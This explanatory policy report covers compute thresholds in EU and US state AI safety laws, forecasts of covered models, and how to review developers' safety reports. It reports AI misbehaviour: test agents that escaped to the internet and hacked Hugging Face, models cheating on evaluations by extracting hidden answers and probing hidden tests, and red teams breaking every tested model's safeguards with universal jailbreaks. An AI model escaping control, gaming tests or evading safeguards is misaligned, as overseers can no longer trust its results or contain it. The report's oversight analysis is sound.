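# Government capacity to review AI safety disclosures as more organisations pass a compute threshold

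## Compute thresholds and the safety reports they require

Several governments now require developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models to write safety documents and to publish them or send them to a public body. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have such laws, and in each the main safety duties begin once training a model has used more than a set amount of computing power. The documents cover what harm the model could do, how the developer tested for it and what safeguards are in place. Because the developer is reporting on a model it means to sell, the laws protect the public only as far as somebody outside the company can judge the reports. Each additional developer that passes the threshold adds to that work, whether or not the public body has staff to do it.

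### What the threshold measures

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication, used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate about six FLOP for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) multiplied by each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^25 FLOP. The laws give thresholds as powers of ten, so a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times as high as one of 10^25.

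Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for a model's danger, which nobody can measure before the model exists. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) argues that more compute generally brings better performance, with occasional surprising leaps. The developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and others can verify it afterwards. Training runs large enough to cross a high threshold also cost millions of dollars, so the threshold exempts small companies, universities and individual researchers. Pistillo and colleagues concede that compute is an imprecise indicator of harm. They want it to serve as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", which implies that a threshold is worth little unless that scrutiny follows.

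According to Pistillo and colleagues, the first legal compute threshold came in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological-sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### Who must report what, and to whom

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Further test | Documents due | Recipient | Deadlines |
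|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, any general-purpose model | 10^23 (indicative) | Generates language, images or video | Technical documentation; summary of training content | AI Office, on request; the public | New models since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | None, but the provider may contest | Notification; serious-incident reports | European Commission and its AI Office | Notification within two weeks; incidents "without undue delay" |
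| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties | Safety framework; model report; internal-use risk summaries; incident reports | Developer's own website for the first two; Office of Emergency Services for the rest | Model report by release; summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | Own website; new office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours; statement every two years |
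| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly audit report | Own website; state emergency management agency; attorney general for incidents and audits | Statement yearly from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028; incidents within 72 hours |

The EU law has two tiers. For the lower tier, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose. This amount is typical of models with one billion parameters trained on large datasets. The figure is only a guide, since the rules may exclude a narrow model above it or cover a versatile one below it. Providers in this tier keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, on request.

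Safety review concerns the upper tier. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so presents systemic risk. Systemic risk means a risk that could significantly affect the EU market through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of it becoming known that it will, so a notification can arrive before training has finished. The provider may include arguments that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk.

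After notification, Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal in *Article 55*, requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, or red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model do harm or to defeat its safeguards in order to find weaknesses. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety chapter commits them to two documents that also appear in the American laws. A safety framework explains how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models in general. A model report gives the risk assessment, test results and safeguards for one model, and companies often publish a version of it called a system card.

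Two EU rules affect how many filings arrive and when. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which the European Commission believes excludes most fine-tuning. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so filings for a batch of older models will be due at about the same time.

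The three American laws are similar. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, found that California and New York require identical frameworks and model reports. All three laws count both integer and floating-point operations, and all include compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the first training run.

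The laws' central duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which has a model above 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A covered developer is an organisation that passes the compute threshold and any further test of this kind. A company with a model that large but less revenue must still report incidents and publish a few basic facts at release, such as the model's languages and intended uses, but the laws' civil penalties for reporting failures apply only to large frontier developers.

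A covered developer's framework must address ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, uses outside assessors and protects the model's parameters from theft. The laws aim at "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or escape from the developer's control. In the model report, the developer summarises its assessments of these risks, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from the published documents, provided they keep the full text for five years.

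Developers publish these documents when they release a model, but some of the danger comes earlier. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, describes a case from July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them instances of an unreleased research model, with the usual safeguards off. The agents found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The states try to catch such risks by requiring covered developers to file a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

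New York and Illinois also require covered developers to register. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a covered developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which lists the developer's names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons. Accredited colleges and universities in the state are exempt for academic research. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a similar statement, as well as a yearly audit by an independent third party. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the audit the most significant difference between Illinois and the other two states.

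### Two routes to more covered developers

Lawmakers can lower the compute threshold. In the EU this takes no new statute, because Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, which it adopts itself, when technical change makes that necessary. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the 10^25 figure as "currently under review", though the review could also raise it. In California the legislature would have to make the change, and the state's Department of Technology will send it recommendations every year, the first by 1 January 2027. The legislature's findings leave room for a wider law by acknowledging that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might come to pose significant catastrophic risk. A lower threshold would bring in, on a date officials know beforehand, every developer whose largest model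 falls between the old and new figures, provided it also meets any revenue test.

The second route doesn't require anyone to change the threshold. Training runs grow, and developers who were once well below the threshold pass it. The European Commission wrote in early 2025 that "a handful of companies" developed models with systemic risk, and added that this might change. None of the four laws has a frontier-relative threshold, which lawmakers would set as a fraction of the largest training run so far and which would rise as runs grow. In the American states, the revenue test somewhat slows the growth in the number of developers with full duties, because a young company with a 10^26 model stays outside those duties until its revenue is high enough. It can then become a covered developer at the start of a year without having trained anything new.

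Officials are not always told when a law begins to cover a new developer. The EU requires notification within two weeks, and New York and Illinois will have registers of covered developers. California has no equivalent, so its officials must identify new covered developers from what the companies publish or file. Often only the developer knows for certain how much compute went into a model. Under the California law, the Department of Technology is to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify.

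### Four levels of checking

Checking a safety filing can take very different amounts of work. Receipt takes the least: the reviewing office, meaning the public body that takes in safety filings or tests models, logs the document and stores it securely. A completeness check confirms that the filing contains everything the law requires, without judging whether any of it is right. For a Californian framework, an official would check that each of the ten topics has an answer. A substantive review judges whether the evidence in the filing supports its safety claims. If a developer reports that testers failed to get weapons advice out of a model, for instance, the reviewer has to work out whether they tried hard enough for their failure to count as evidence of safety. An independent re-test takes the most work, because the government or its contractor runs its own tests, which require access to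 the model, computing power and people who know how to attack it.

The American laws require less of the government than the least demanding of these levels for their two central documents, the framework and the model report. Developers publish both on their own websites, and no state office has to receive or read them. The New York Act lets the state's office later require developers to submit their frameworks. The government must receive internal-use summaries and tightly limit who may see them. Disclosure statements get something closer to a completeness check, since the New York and Illinois offices decide what the form must contain, publish a list of those who have filed, and can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing statement or uncorrected false information.

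Incident reports are the only filings that all three states must review, though none of the laws defines "review". Qualifying incidents should be rare. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth involves a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The required report is also brief, covering the date, why the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what occurred (California and New York also provide for a note on whether internal use was involved). An official could confirm within minutes that a report is complete, but would have to request much more information before judging the developer's account of the cause.

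SB 53 provides little basis for judging the substance of a developer's framework. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, but a weak plan can satisfy the law if it is described honestly. The attorney general can sue a covered developer for making a materially false statement or failing to follow its own framework. To win such a case, the state would need something close to a substantive review, and perhaps a re-test, but nothing obliges it to look for violations. In Illinois, a private auditor will judge each year whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and reporting rules. The state itself again only receives a copy, which is redacted.

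The EU requires a substantive review in only one case. When a provider argues that its model presents no systemic risk despite passing 10^25, the Commission must decide whether the arguments hold, though this review covers only the model's classification. Otherwise, the AI Office may review models but does not have to. Since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it may demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It could therefore take any model through all four levels. The Office has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and to use its formal powers only if those leave a case unresolved.

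## How many organisations and models a threshold covers

A reviewing office's workload depends on how many developers are covered and how many new models need their own report. Official figures for both are scarce and developers seldom disclose how much compute they used, so most of the numbers are outside researchers' estimates.

### Official figures

The AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. That list would be the most direct count of models in the EU's upper tier. The Commission writes in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, but it doesn't give the number of providers or notifications.

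The AI Office's first formal requests for information give a rough upper bound on the number of organisations that provide systemic-risk models. The Office sent the requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler. They went to more than 30 companies, according to *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*, in the trade publication GRIP. The recipients were providers of general-purpose models of any size, and those with systemic-risk models got additional questions, so probably a good deal fewer than 30 organisations provide systemic-risk models.

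The closest thing to a count of models comes from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted the summaries of training content that every provider of general-purpose models must publish. By early August the group had found 39, and it believed about 20 more models should have had one. The number of models is hard to infer from these figures because Google covers a whole family of models in one document, while Anthropic and Mistral publish separate ones.

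New York should soon have a firmer count of the developers its law covers. Its registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and covered developers must register by 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) found that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any covered company. The state's published list of filers would be the first official American count.

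### Kumar and Manning's forecast

The most detailed public forecast is in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). They estimate how much compute the world will spend on training released models each year, then how many models of each size that compute would produce. Their data cover 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in the research institute Epoch AI's database of "notable" models. A model is notable if it was state of the art, widely cited, widely used, expensive to train or historically important.

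Kumar and Manning begin with growth in the total compute used for all AI work. Training compute in the database grew by a factor of 6.3 a year. A forecast by Romeo Dean, based on chip production, chip efficiency and the share of chips that AI companies use, gives a factor of 3.4 a year. Kumar and Manning give Dean's figure three times the weight of the historical one, which yields 0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3, or about 4.1 a year. They acknowledge that the weighting is subjective.

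Companies use most of this compute to serve customers and run experiments rather than to train models they release. Kumar and Manning assume that 40 percent goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

The last step is to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. Historically, models of size *m* or smaller, where *m* is a fraction of the size of the year's largest model, have used a share *m^k* of all training compute, with *k* between about 0.9 and 1.1. If *k* = 1, models at least a tenth as large as the largest use 90 percent of the compute. Models between a hundredth and a tenth as large use 9 percent, and those in the next tenfold band down use 0.9 percent. Since the models in each band are also about ten times smaller than those in the band above, every band contains about the same number of models.

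That number depends on the share of compute that the largest training run uses. Each band has room for about 5 models if that run uses half the compute, and about 56 if it uses 5 percent. Kumar and Manning draw this share at random from between 5 and 50 percent, favouring the low end because they expect more developers to train at the largest scale. They run the calculation 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 percent interval in brackets.

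| Threshold (FLOP) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

By the end of 2028, a threshold of 10^25 covers about twice as many models as one of 10^26. The ratio is much larger in earlier years. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 at the end of 2026 would increase the number of models covered from 24 to 77. The ratio falls over time because hardly any models had reached 10^26 at the start, and each year's releases then add to the count above both thresholds.

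The counts include old models as well as new ones, but a model report creates work mainly in the year the model comes out. In the median estimates, 22 new models pass 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028. At 10^26, the yearly number rises from 7 to 34. But the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest one stays at 14 to 16 a year, which is why some researchers favour a threshold that moves with the frontier.

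The reliability of these figures depends largely on the growth rate. Giving the faster historical rate only a tenth of the weight lowers the 2028 medians to 150 models above 10^25 and 64 above 10^26, while giving it half raises them to 195 and 101. Kumar and Manning also ran their model on the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside its 90 percent interval. In 2023, four models had passed 10^25, which matched the median prediction. But they had used data from those same years to choose the model's settings, so the test shows that the model fits the past and is weaker evidence of how well it predicts.

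### Epoch AI's forecast

A month later, Epoch AI, the institute behind the database, published its own forecast, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It starts from the largest training run instead of the total. Epoch estimates the size of each year's largest run by multiplying investment in the computing cluster by performance per dollar and by the length of the run. It then takes the historical spread of model sizes below the largest, adjusts it for the number of models expected near the top, and samples that year's notable models from it. Three of the inputs differ between scenarios.

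| Scenario | Cost of largest cluster in 2030 | Models near the largest run, 2030 | New notable models in 2030 | Above 10^26 by start of 2027 | Above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 68 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 162 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 310 | about 80 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, investment stops growing once companies have finished the clusters already under construction, and only one or two developers keep spending at that level. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP still grows sixfold in three years, because ordinary models also pass a fixed threshold once the largest training runs are far beyond it.

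The two median forecasts for the end of 2026 are close, at 24 and about 30 models, but they diverge afterwards. Epoch expects about 80 models above 10^26 by 2028, while Kumar and Manning expect that many at the end of that year. The agreement on 2026 is weaker evidence than it looks because both teams extrapolated from the same database. Epoch's back-test was stricter than Kumar and Manning's because it withheld the later data when fitting the model. Its prediction of new models in 2024 was off by an average of 5 across the four highest thresholds when it used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when it used data up to 2019.

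### Models missing from both forecasts

Both forecasts undercount models well below the frontier. When Epoch published its projection, it knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, the EU's guide figure for general-purpose models. Only 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had a compute estimate to extrapolate from. The true number was therefore about four times the number in the forecasting data. A mid-sized model that sets no records and attracts few citations doesn't enter the database, but the law may still cover it.

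The number of models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP has grown fast. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counted two in 2017, 32 by 2022 and 127 by October 2024, plus another 94 that had probably passed that level. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* found that almost half of the models above 10^23 FLOP had weights (the model's parameters) that anyone could download, and that most of those were between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP.

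For safety filings, the undercount matters more each year, because 10^25 is falling behind the frontier as 10^23 did before it. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, three models pass 10^28 by the end of 2028, which would put the EU threshold a thousand times below the largest runs. If smaller models get a larger share of compute than the database suggests (*k* between 0.5 and 0.7), the 2028 median rises from 165 to 359 models above 10^25, but only from 81 to 113 above 10^26. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would then roughly triple the number of models covered, instead of doubling it. Tripling is probably closer to the truth for a threshold far below the frontier, although nobody knows the right value of *k*.

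The forecasts also leave out unreleased models. Kumar and Manning count only released models, and a model enters Epoch's database only once the public knows about it. A developer may therefore have to give an American state an internal-use summary for a model that appears in neither forecast.

### The forecasts against events in 2026

Some of the forecasts' inputs have held up well. Kumar and Manning assumed that AI compute would grow about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew at roughly that rate in both 2024 and 2025. OpenAI is only one company, though it is among the largest users of AI compute.

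The largest known training runs have grown much more slowly. Epoch AI estimated that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Its summary from the second half of 2026 still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, part of the reason is that OpenAI used less compute for the initial training of GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because chips were short and further training on reasoning tasks offered cheaper gains. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he did not expect a new initial training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Kumar and Manning's median estimate was two models above 10^27 by the end of 2026, though their interval includes zero.

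The forecasts for the end of 2025 were 7 and about 10 models above 10^26. Epoch's public estimates put three models above that threshold: Grok-3, Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Others may well have passed it without public knowledge, since leading developers now publish fewer details of their training. The number of models the American laws cover may also be higher than estimates of initial training suggest, because those laws add the compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Still, the public evidence points to the lower half of Kumar and Manning's interval for 2025, though it is too limited to determine the number for 2026.

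If companies are spreading their compute over several medium-sized runs instead of one huge one, the two forecasts change in opposite directions. In Kumar and Manning's model, a smaller share for the largest run means more models in every band, and therefore more filings. In Epoch's, a smaller largest run lowers the projected compute of every other model too, so fewer pass 10^26. Slower growth in the biggest runs therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewing office's work will grow slowly.

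### From models to organisations

Neither forecast says how many organisations will be responsible for these models. The best evidence is a table from mid-2025 in which Epoch AI lists 33 models with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more. They come from 12 developers:

| Developer | Models above 10^25 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 |
| Google | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI, Zhipu | 2 each |
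| Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia | 1 each |

Developers average 2.75 models each, but the three with the most models account for 19 of the 33, or just over six each. The overall average should rise as established developers add models. Dividing the forecast number of models by each of these averages gives a rough range for the number of organisations.

| Threshold and date | Models (median forecast) | Organisations at 6.3 models each | Organisations at 2.75 models each |
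|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25, end of 2026 | 77 | 12 | 28 |
| 10^25, end of 2028 | 165 | 26 | 60 |
| 10^26, end of 2026 | 24 | 4 | 9 |
| 10^26, end of 2028 | 81 | 13 | 29 |

For the EU in 2026, the lower end of the range looks more plausible, because the AI Office sent its requests to only 30-odd providers across both tiers. For the American states, five to ten covered developers at the end of 2026 is a reasonable guess. When Epoch searched for large models in 2025, it found seven developers with enough hardware for large-scale training: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. Anthropic is an eighth, because it appears on the list of large models.

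#### Errors in the compute estimates

Outsiders can calculate training compute fairly well when a developer publishes the size of the model and its training data. Otherwise, Epoch AI often infers compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Across its whole database, Epoch considers its "confident" figures accurate to within a factor of 3, its "likely" ones to within 10 and its "speculative" ones to within 30.

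Errors of this size matter most for models close to a threshold. Eight of the 33 models have low-precision estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 or less, so an average error could mean that any of them is actually below 10^25. Epoch also lists 22 models that it thinks are below 10^25 but cannot rule out being above it. The true number of models above 10^25 in mid-2025 could have been from about 25 to 55. Only Grok-3 was clearly above 10^26. Epoch's central estimate for Claude Opus 4 was 1.5 × 10^26, but its probable range ran from 0.5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^26.

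A regulator can demand the developer's own compute figure, which removes much of this uncertainty for companies that come forward but is less help in finding those that don't. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU's threshold and the revoked American executive order both relied on developers' self-reported compute figures.

#### Revenue, place of release and modified models

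At 10^26, the American revenue test for now excludes neither of the developers on Epoch's list, xAI (with its affiliates) and Anthropic, because both take in well over $500 million a year. If a state lowered the threshold to 10^25 and kept the test, the developers most likely to be exempt would be the start-ups Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu, which make up 3 of the 12 developers at that level but only 6 of the 33 models. The test will also matter more at 10^26 as hardware improves. Epoch expects computing performance per dollar to grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which would make the same training run about 40 percent cheaper after two years, so companies with less revenue could afford it.

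The number of models a threshold covers depends partly on where developers offer them. Kumar and Manning note that neither the EU nor the United States would regulate a model that its developer trained and released only in another jurisdiction, such as China. This could affect many models, because a quarter of the known models above 10^23 come from China, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Three of the 12 developers above 10^25 are Chinese, with four models between them. In the EU, AIAL could find a training summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. AIAL thinks this gap should be of particular interest to the AI Office, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 and other recent Chinese models are reportedly comparable to the larger American ones. It is unclear from the missing summaries how many of these providers are required to file one. A model with downloadable weights can reach European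 users even if its developer does no business there.

Modified models could raise the count. Epoch treats all versions built on one training run as a single model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, count once. The EU's one-third rule excludes most fine-tuning by other companies. But Transformer reports that the cost of later training is becoming comparable to that of the initial run, so more modified versions may cross the one-third threshold. Developers already interpret the boundary between versions differently. AIAL found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and could not tell whether OpenAI regards the two as one model.

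### From counts to filings

In a state with California's rules, *D* covered developers releasing *N* new models a year would produce roughly 5*D* + *N* documents a year. This counts one framework and four internal-use summaries for each developer and one model report for each new model, but excludes incident reports and registrations.

In 2026, with 4 to 9 developers and 17 new models above 10^26, the formula gives about 40 to 60 documents. By 2028, with 13 to 29 developers and 34 new models, it gives about 100 to 180. With a threshold of 10^25 in 2028, it gives about 180 to 350. Applying the revenue test and excluding models that never reach the American market would lower these ranges, while including the missing smaller models would raise them, particularly at 10^25. Developers that cover several models in one report would also reduce the number of documents, but each document would take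 longer to read.

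## What it takes to review one safety report

The number of documents is a poor measure of how much work they take to review, because an incident report may be a few sentences long while a model report can be as long as a book. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is about 210 pages long. The two names refer to one model in two configurations. Fable is generally available, with extra safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking, and Mythos has looser safeguards for customers Anthropic has vetted.

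| Chapter | Pages | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations under Anthropic's risk policy | 31 | Chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research; overall alignment risk |
| Cyber | 14 | Hacking ability; safeguards against misuse |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests; child safety; mental health; political bias |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Malicious use of AI agents; influence campaigns; instructions hidden in what the model reads |
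| Alignment | 49 | Whether the model behaves as its developer intends |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
| Capabilities | 40 | Coding, science, professional work |

An office concerned only with catastrophic risk could start with the chapters on the risk policy, cyber and alignment, which total 94 pages. A substantive review of them has seven steps, from a clerical check to a decision about whether to retest the model.

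### Completeness and the developer's own framework

A legal or policy generalist can do the completeness check with a list of what the law requires. California's list for a model report is short, and the EU's Code of Practice includes more items. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives officials a detailed checklist for one of the Code's commitments, on who at the company oversees, owns and monitors risk and who provides assurance.

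The usual mistake at this step is to assume that a section with the right heading contains the required information. Anthropic's card has a section called "External testing", but it mostly says that outside evaluators took part, and the details of their work are in other chapters. An official who read only that section would not know the extent of the outside testing, which the California law requires developers to report.

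A reviewer can also find contradictions on a careful first reading. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the summary originally rated alignment risk "low" while the detailed chapter rated it "very low". Anthropic later corrected the summary, along with several charts that used the name Mythos instead of Fable. Reviewers don't need technical training to find errors like these, but they do have to read both passages.

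The reviewer then compares the report with the developer's safety framework to see whether the company ran the assessments it promised and acted on the results as the framework requires. This takes someone who understands both legal commitments and test results. Anthropic has two relevant documents, a Responsible Scaling Policy that covers catastrophic risks and a Frontier Compliance Framework that explains how the company meets the California law and the EU Code.

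Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. A reviewer would look up which safeguards the framework requires at CB-1, confirm that Fable 5.1 has them, and find out what further results would have led Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2.

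A developer can fail this step without openly breaking a promise by discounting a result that reaches a threshold. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run a covert influence campaign. The score fell within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to show differences between strong models and because the targets were simulated people. Both reasons may be sound, but they don't settle whether the model reaches the threshold. A reviewer should ask whether Anthropic would have accepted a low score on the same test as reassurance, and when it will have a better test.

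### Whether the tests measure the risk

Developers can't test directly whether a model would help to build a new biological weapon, so they test safer tasks that call for similar skills. For the CB-2 threshold, the tests of Mythos 5.1 included designing RNA sequences and predicting which variants of a virus shell package genetic material properly. Only a biologist can judge how much these skills have in common with weapons development. When such a test fails, it is usually because it measures textbook knowledge when the real obstacle is laboratory skill or judgement. Cyber and alignment tests raise the same problem and need different specialists, so one reviewer can rarely do this step alone.

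Even a well-chosen test can give a misleading score if the model cheats. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model may seem to have solved a hard task when it has only exploited a flaw in the task or its environment.

In June, the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer, or by using early submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need to complete software tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13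 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

The scoring rule therefore changed the result by a factor of more than 20. METR regarded none of the three figures as robust, and relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. If a developer reported only the 11.3-hour figure, a reviewer could not see the problem. Reviewers should ask for the number of cheating attempts and the score under each scoring rule.

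### Whether the testers found the model's full ability

A low score may mean that the model is incapable, or that the testers gave it poor instructions, too few attempts or too little computing power. Telling which takes an engineer who has run such tests. The engineer would check how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and whether the testers used a version without safeguards, since safeguards may make a model refuse questions it could answer.

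According to Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, OpenAI counted each refusal as a success when it tested GPT-6 Astra, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This rule may overstate the danger, which is better than understating it in a safety test, but it makes OpenAI's scores hard to compare with those of a company that counts refusals as failures.

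Tests can also be too easy to show where a model's ability ends. When METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model METR had tried before had solved. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's ability from these tasks and said it would have to develop more hard ones. A reviewer needs to know whether the evidence in a safety report supports an upper limit on what the model can do or only a lower limit, which is a much weaker claim.

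### The red team and the safeguards

AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting around a model's safety rules. The time they took to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. A red team that stopped after an hour could therefore have reported that a model's safeguards held, when a few more hours of testing would have broken them.

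Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and the card has about four pages on internal and external attempts to defeat the cyber safeguards. A security specialist would want to know how many people attacked the model and for how long, what they were trying to get from it, whether they could see its reasoning, and who paid them.

Summaries of a safety report are most likely to mislead about how independent the testing was. Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 tests itself, and Martino Lena notes that it did not give AISI access to the model before release. It did give access to METR (2026), which assessed how far the model could speed up AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own over 10 business days. Anthropic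 could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final wording. Anthropic can fairly say that outside findings on AI research were consistent with its own, but METR's work doesn't make Anthropic's conclusions about biological weapons any more credible.

Three weeks later, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) said that external evaluators, including METR, had tested that model before release. METR (2026) wrote that it had used five tasks, had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds and had not assessed the model's alignment. OpenAI's lawyers had to approve METR's post about its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the lawyers changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers against treating the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

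The reviewer must also check that the company tested the safeguards as customers will encounter them. The usual mistake is to treat a result for one version of the model as evidence about another. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 respond differently to dangerous requests although they are the same model underneath, so Anthropic has to state which one each test used. On its own website, Anthropic adds safety instructions to every conversation, which improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A business that builds a product on the model without such instructions may get worse results. By contrast, the tests of malicious agent use in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 left out safeguards that the company applies in production, so they probably make the product look less safe than it is.

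Timing matters for the same reason. METR (2026) recorded its observations of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release. A developer can keep training a model during such a gap, so a reviewing engineer would ask what changed and which tests the developer repeated.

### Accepting, asking or testing again

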